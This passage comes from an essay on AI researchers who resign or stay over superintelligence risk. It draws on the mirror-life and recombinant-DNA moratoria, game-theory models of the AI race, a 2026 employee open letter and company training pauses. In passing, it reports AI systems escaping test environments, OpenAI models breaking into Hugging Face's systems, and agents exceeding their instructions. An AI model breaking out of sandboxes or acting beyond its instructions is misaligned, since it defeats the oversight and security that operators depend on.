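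Leike had led OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligence. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem, but he said his team struggled to get what it needed, according to TIME. He then went to another frontier company to do similar research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month as Leike amid disputes over safety and soon co-founded a new company to build superintelligence. Both men left because of how OpenAI handled the danger, but they stayed in the field.

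Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk than Coxon. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him his vested shares, which were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. OpenAI later said, after a public outcry, that it would not take vested shares away from former staff.

Sharma's case is harder to interpret. He had run a research team at Anthropic whose work included developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his farewell letter he said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he did not say what had happened. He was worried about AI, bioweapons and the state of the wider world, and planned to move back to Britain and "become invisible". He may have concluded that the work was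 wrong, or he may just have wanted a different life.

Journalists often group such cases together, which can make a wave of resignations seem driven more by fear of human extinction than it was. In the week that Sharma left, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. CNN (2026) also discussed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI had dismissed after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denied.

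When a good safety researcher resigns and a worse one takes over, the direct effect is to raise the risk, and only the first researcher's public warnings or later work could make up for it. A capabilities researcher's departure directly lowers the risk. But such departures may be undercounted, because newspapers' lists of resignations don't include an engineer who quietly leaves a frontier company to write hospital software, or a student who decides never to apply.

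### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, warned in the journal *Science* against making one. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that few natural enemies would keep them from spreading.

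Without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, the scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should make clear they would not support the attempt. Their position puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to start. But in AI, people who want companies to stop usually have to show that continuing is dangerous.

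Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the work after studying the risks. Most of her co-authors gave up much less. They included specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity who had never tried to make mirror life and were not going to. Adamala's decision is therefore better evidence about whether fear can change a scientist's own work than the number of signatures is.

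She and her co-authors also did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror organism, so researchers could keep much of the expected benefit while giving up the most dangerous goal.

Scientists continued the discussion in 2025 at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. It was harder to decide how far short of a mirror cell research should stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that such research should continue because it was useful and mirror bacteria were still a distant prospect. Zhu may be right, but it is telling that scientists argued more about restricting research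 already under way than about banning an organism that nobody could yet make.

### What made stopping easier

Mirror-life researchers and Coxon both stopped because of a danger that had not yet materialised, but in very different circumstances.

| | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI, as Coxon described it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the dangerous result | At least a decade | Perhaps a couple of years |
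| Personal cost of stopping | One line of research | A job and his unvested shares |
| Alternatives | Mirror-image molecules and ordinary synthetic cells | Commentary, auditing or work for a regulator |
| Competition | Few laboratories, and no product to sell | Rival companies and rival countries |
| Colleagues | Dozens of scientists gave the warning together | Colleagues agreed with him, but he left alone |

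The mirror-life researchers had the advantage in every row, so the comparison can't show which condition mattered most. Other cases help a little. The flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 also acted together, but they already had their main results and most of them expected to resume. Acting together was enough to get them to pause for about a year, but not to give up the work. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his wealth, so the prospect of a large financial loss does not stop everyone from giving up the work.

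Competition seems to matter a great deal in researchers' explanations. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project alone and under suspicion, but by then Germany had dropped out of the race that brought him there. Adamala had no rival about to finish a mirror bacterium. Coxon is unusual because he left when the race was most intense, which is also when colleagues could most easily tell themselves that leaving would achieve nothing.

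Researchers may also find it easier to give up dangerous work before anyone has built a product, when the field has few employees, no shareholders and no customers who depend on it. Adamala could stop working on a mirror cell and keep her laboratory, but Coxon would have had to leave his job to stop pursuing superintelligence, because the company decides what to build. Scientists who want to end a dangerous line of research may therefore have their best chance before it works, although the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

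### What one resignation achieves

Coxon's departure probably had very little direct effect on the pace of AI. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", and Anthropic had thousands of other employees and could hire a replacement. In the earlier example, one resignation from a field of 1,000 people lowered the risk by 0.0019 percentage points, and Coxon's field was larger than that.

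The public effect was much larger. By 13 September his posts had drawn 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million.

Within about two days of the resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

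It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he had already been calling for regulation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for slowing down in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, because several AI systems had recently escaped from their test environments. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres during the year, which made them more willing to hear bad news about AI.

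Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is evidence of Coxon's influence but does not indicate whether he was right.

Some critics thought the researcher had wasted the attention he received. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the researcher offered no documents, named no project that a regulator could shut down and proposed no specific law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such general warnings would frighten the public and lead to "terrible policy". The criticism of the researcher's evidence is fair because he revealed no secret wrongdoing and most of what he said was already public. But he did suggest that companies agree not to accelerate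 the use of AI to improve AI. Forlini also thought the researcher's lack of detail might help other researchers admit they were uneasy without having to prove a scandal.

Even a small chance of changing policy can outweigh the direct effect of leaving. If the publicity from a resignation had a one in a thousand chance of producing a law that cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, the expected reduction would be 0.005 points, more than twice the direct effect in the earlier example. If Lorenz is right that such a law is more likely to be harmful, the same calculation counts against resigning publicly. Researchers also cannot count on an audience as large as Coxon's. Sharma, who was more senior, left the same company seven months earlier with a similar warning and received less than a hundredth as many views.

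Staying would have let Coxon keep arguing with colleagues and watching what the company did. But leaving before his shares vested made his warning more believable, because an employee who stays can't so easily show that they mean it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton then confirmed the warning while still working at Anthropic, which he could not do, and the public effect came from his warning and their confirmation together.

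Coxon asked whether other researchers should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not tell them to resign. He had called for different conditions himself about six weeks before he left, when he and other employees signed the July letter.

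## Staying while asking everyone to slow down

Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith also signed the July letter, but stayed at Anthropic when Coxon left. Some worried researchers who stay say, in effect, "I would stop if the others did." They are claiming that stopping would achieve a lot if everyone did it but little if they did it alone, whereas the replaceability argument implies that stopping is pointless. They are also promising to stop if every rival does.

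### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to stop building more powerful AI. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of them, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), counting everything it cares about, including profit and survival. The other company has the same preferences.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 4 in the stag hunt | 0 in both |
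| Company continues | 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the stag hunt | 1 in both |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains a point by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. Promises alone don't help, because each company does best by breaking its promise while the other keeps it. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining companies that cheat.

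The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. In this game the company prefers to stop if its rival will. If it thinks the chance of that is *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should stop if

*p* > ½

If being left behind were worse, say −2 instead of 0, the company would need to be more than 75% confident. Two companies that both want to stop could keep racing for years because neither is confident enough that the other will stop.

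Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation where everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. This is true of both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The two games differ only in whether a company would keep going after its rival had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, so someone who sincerely says "I would stop if the others did" is describing a stag hunt.

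Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they choose every month. A company that secretly breaks a joint pause gains one point in the first month, but loses two points in every month after its rival finds out and resumes. The threat of retaliation works only if companies can catch each other quickly. It fails if a few months of secret work could produce superintelligence, because there might be no later months in which to respond.

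Neither game describes people who would rather everyone continued than everyone stopped. These people may include many of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey who did not want slower progress, even if every project slowed equally.

### Telling the two games apart

The best evidence would be what a company does after confirming that its rivals have stopped. Until then, outsiders can look at what it does to reassure its rivals. In a stag hunt, a company that wants to stop has a reason to let inspectors into its own laboratories first, since proof that it has stopped makes its rivals more willing to stop too. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, rivals would learn from the same proof only that they can pull ahead. Support for a binding treaty is weaker evidence, because companies in either game would prefer an enforced halt to a race.

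A private survey could also ask researchers whether they would want their own company to continue if they were certain that every other company had stopped. Those who said yes would be in a prisoner's dilemma, or would not want a halt at all.

An employee and an employer may face different incentives. A researcher who stops while the company continues may lose a salary and unvested shares. If the whole industry slows down, the researcher probably keeps the job, though the shares may lose value. Asking for a general slowdown therefore costs an employee much less than resigning, even if the same fear motivates both.

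### What the signatories asked for

The organisers published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated.

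A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. That evening someone compared a slightly later list with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer. Mowshowitz reprints the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories in the first-day copy | Share of staff that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
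| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated |

The total was 1,224 the next day, when Mowshowitz wrote about the letter, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The percentages are rough, and they understate support among researchers if recruiters and sales staff were less likely to sign. The 90% or more of employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the letter or may avoid signing anything.

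The signatories did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause", only the means to slow down later. Mowshowitz thought leaving out a pause was deliberate and wise, because people could sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature or didn't expect AI to kill everyone.

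Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the wording was too soft because "emerging risks" could mean either the past month's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Because of that ambiguity, nobody can tell from the total how many signatories expect a catastrophe, or how many would accept a slowdown today.

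### The reasons in seventy comments

Seventy of the first-day signatories added a public comment in a personal capacity. Sorting the comments takes some judgement, so most of the numbers below are approximate. One comment can count in several rows.

| What the commenter wrote | Comments |
|---|---|
| Called for companies or countries to coordinate | About 30 |
| Mentioned a race or competitive pressure | About 20 |
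| Wanted a slowdown as an option in case it is needed | About 15 |
| Said outright that nobody can or will stop alone | 5 |
| Promised to stop their own work | 0 |

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said much the same, and concluded that people need to build a way for everyone to slow down together. Few commenters discussed what their own employers were doing, but Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Scholz thought those dynamics made a catastrophe much more likely.

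Some commenters described a prisoner's dilemma and others a stag hunt, though none used either term. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries serve their own interests by going as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off going slower. If so, they would keep going even if their rivals stopped. Chang Sun, also of OpenAI, worried that everyone would race out of fear of what others might do. That fear would disappear if each could be sure the others had slowed down.

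Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the bigger threat. So companies could be in a stag hunt with domestic rivals while governments are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

The commenters also disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the kind of work that Coxon gave up six weeks after these comments. Joseph wrote that AI models were already speeding up his team's work considerably and that it would be prudent to have a way to slow down.

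These comments do not show that all 70 people would continue their work whatever happened, because they were not asked to promise anything. The commenters are also only 6% of the first-day signatories and probably feel more strongly than the rest. Still, commenters who believe that nobody will stop alone could easily have offered to stop if others did, and none of the 70 made that offer.

### What a signature is worth

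Most signatories risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, several of its cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Axios reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, so some may have expected trouble, but anonymity protected them from it. Someone who would never stop work could sign as easily as someone who would stop tomorrow, so we can't tell from a signature whether the signer would stop.

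A signature can be useful in a stag hunt, where each side's main problem is doubt about the other, even if it demands little of the signer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Nathan and Hyams had suspected that scientists wrongly believe their colleagues are indifferent. A public list of more than a thousand names helps correct that mistake, although it cannot stop anyone from cheating.

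### A pledge to stop if others do

In May 2026, two months before the letter, the online post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a much more demanding test. The idea drew partly on biologists' agreement not to make mirror bacteria. Researchers would promise to stop work for at least *K* months on anything that advances AI, if at least *N* employees at each frontier company made the same promise. The post left both numbers open and suggested first surveying employees on whether any version would appeal to them.

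Signatories could keep their pledge by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out, or coming to work and refusing to do anything but safety research. A website would keep their names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company. The proposer thought even an unfinished tally would impress governments more than an open letter, because it would count people willing to make a personal sacrifice.

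The pledge suits a stag hunt, because nobody has to stop until enough others have promised to. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each person would still prefer to keep working after the others had stopped, and the pledge has no penalty for doing so. People who expected the trigger never to be reached could also sign without intending to stop. So the number of signatures might overstate how many people were willing to give something up, though probably by less than an ordinary petition would.

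Requiring *N* people at each company makes the trigger hard to reach. The proposer had seven companies in mind: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If one had only a 10% chance and the others stayed at 80%, the overall chance would fall below 3%. One company's chance could easily be that low, since Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter, which was far easier to sign. Leaving out the reluctant companies would make the trigger easier to reach, but then the people who stopped would know that some rivals were still racing.

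The proposal lists several other obstacles:

- **Jobs and visas.** A company could dismiss people who walked out. Someone on an H-1B visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor.
- **Secrecy.** The organisers would have to confirm where each person worked without alerting the employer, and the proposer knew of no way to do this without risk.
- **China.** Researchers at Chinese companies might face more government scrutiny and punishments worse than losing a job.
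- **Doubt.** People may not sign if they think a stoppage would change nothing.

A reader of the proposal raised another problem, that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, so companies could keep advancing while much of their staff stayed home. The proposer replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that it may soon be too late for a walkout to have a major impact. AI systems now do a growing share of research, so researchers may lose their power to slow the field just as their reasons for doing so become stronger.

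### Three pauses in 2026

Frontier companies did slow down in 2026, without waiting for their rivals.

| Company and date | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model might be critically dangerous at hacking |
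| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, not in response to any incident |

These pauses had financial costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great expense as well as delays to frontier research, and estimates that the company's new monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Liu (2026), writing in Chinese for Yicai, notes in *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* that OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Anthropic announced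 its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when bad news could have hurt its new shareholders.

The pauses therefore count against the strongest version of Gao's claim, that nobody is willing to stop alone. But they were short, and each company kept much of its business and research going. After the August pause, Altman still expected to release new models soon and said only later ones would be delayed. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using the model.

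The September pause lasted from the 20th to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During the pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who had signed the July letter. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

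None of the pauses tested whether a company would stop if its rivals did, because each company was reacting to problems with its own models or safeguards. Rivals also had little chance to join them. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August only after some of the work had resumed, so no competitor could have joined for the full two weeks. An announced start date and some way for outsiders to check the pause would have given rivals more assurance. Liu reports that some commenters suspected the August pause was marketing, and that others asked how outsiders could tell a safety pause from a training run that was going badly.

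Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a pause with rival companies, though he thought agreement might be hard to reach. By the end of the month he had joined other industry leaders in publicly calling for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused at different times and for different reasons.

### Whether six weeks is long

Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That description is reasonable as a measure of what Anthropic gave up, since a six-week delay could halve a three-month lead over a rival.

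Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length. At the same ratio, Anthropic would have to delay for well over a year to postpone the danger by a month. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, but a large gap between the delay and its effect is plausible because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and its competitors did not have to stop.

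These two figures help explain why a worried company might slow down only a little. The company bears most of the losses from its delay, while everyone shares the small reduction in risk. If several companies delayed together, none would fall behind the others, and the risk would probably drop further. This is a good argument for coordination, but companies that use it should also be trying to make coordination happen.

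Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to slow AI development. Amodei supports legislation to slow frontier development but thinks stopping or pausing it would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

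Lifland's plan makes most sense in a stag hunt, where a pause that sets one side back could convince the other that stopping is safe. If China is in a prisoner's dilemma, the pause would shorten America's lead without making China more willing to stop, and the negotiators would need to offer more than reassurance. Amodei wants everyone to slow down, which is a narrower position than "I would stop if the others did". He has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

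### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Biologists collectively paused some of their research in 1974. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, where it would multiply. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment of this kind after colleagues objected.

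In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Several of the signatories worked with the new methods themselves, so they were giving up experiments they could have done. As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied.

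In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, and that a few experiments should wait. The pause had lasted about seven months. In 1976, NIH turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded.

Collective restraint was easier for these biologists than it is for AI companies. Only a few laboratories had mastered the methods, and many of their leaders knew one another. The biologists asked colleagues to give up particular experiments, not the whole field. A scientist who secretly continued might have published first, but would have risked their reputation and grants without gaining a permanent advantage over everyone else. Even scientists who cared mainly about their careers therefore had a reason to comply.

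Less money was also at stake, although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would by then be harder to reach, because most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

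The biologists could also end their pause by using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory and keeping the riskiest experiments in stricter containment. The flu researchers who paused in 2012 expected to resume once officials had agreed on safeguards. AI companies can add monitoring and tighten security during a pause of a few weeks, as OpenAI did. But Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control, so companies that agreed to stop until they could build it safely would not know how long they would have to wait.
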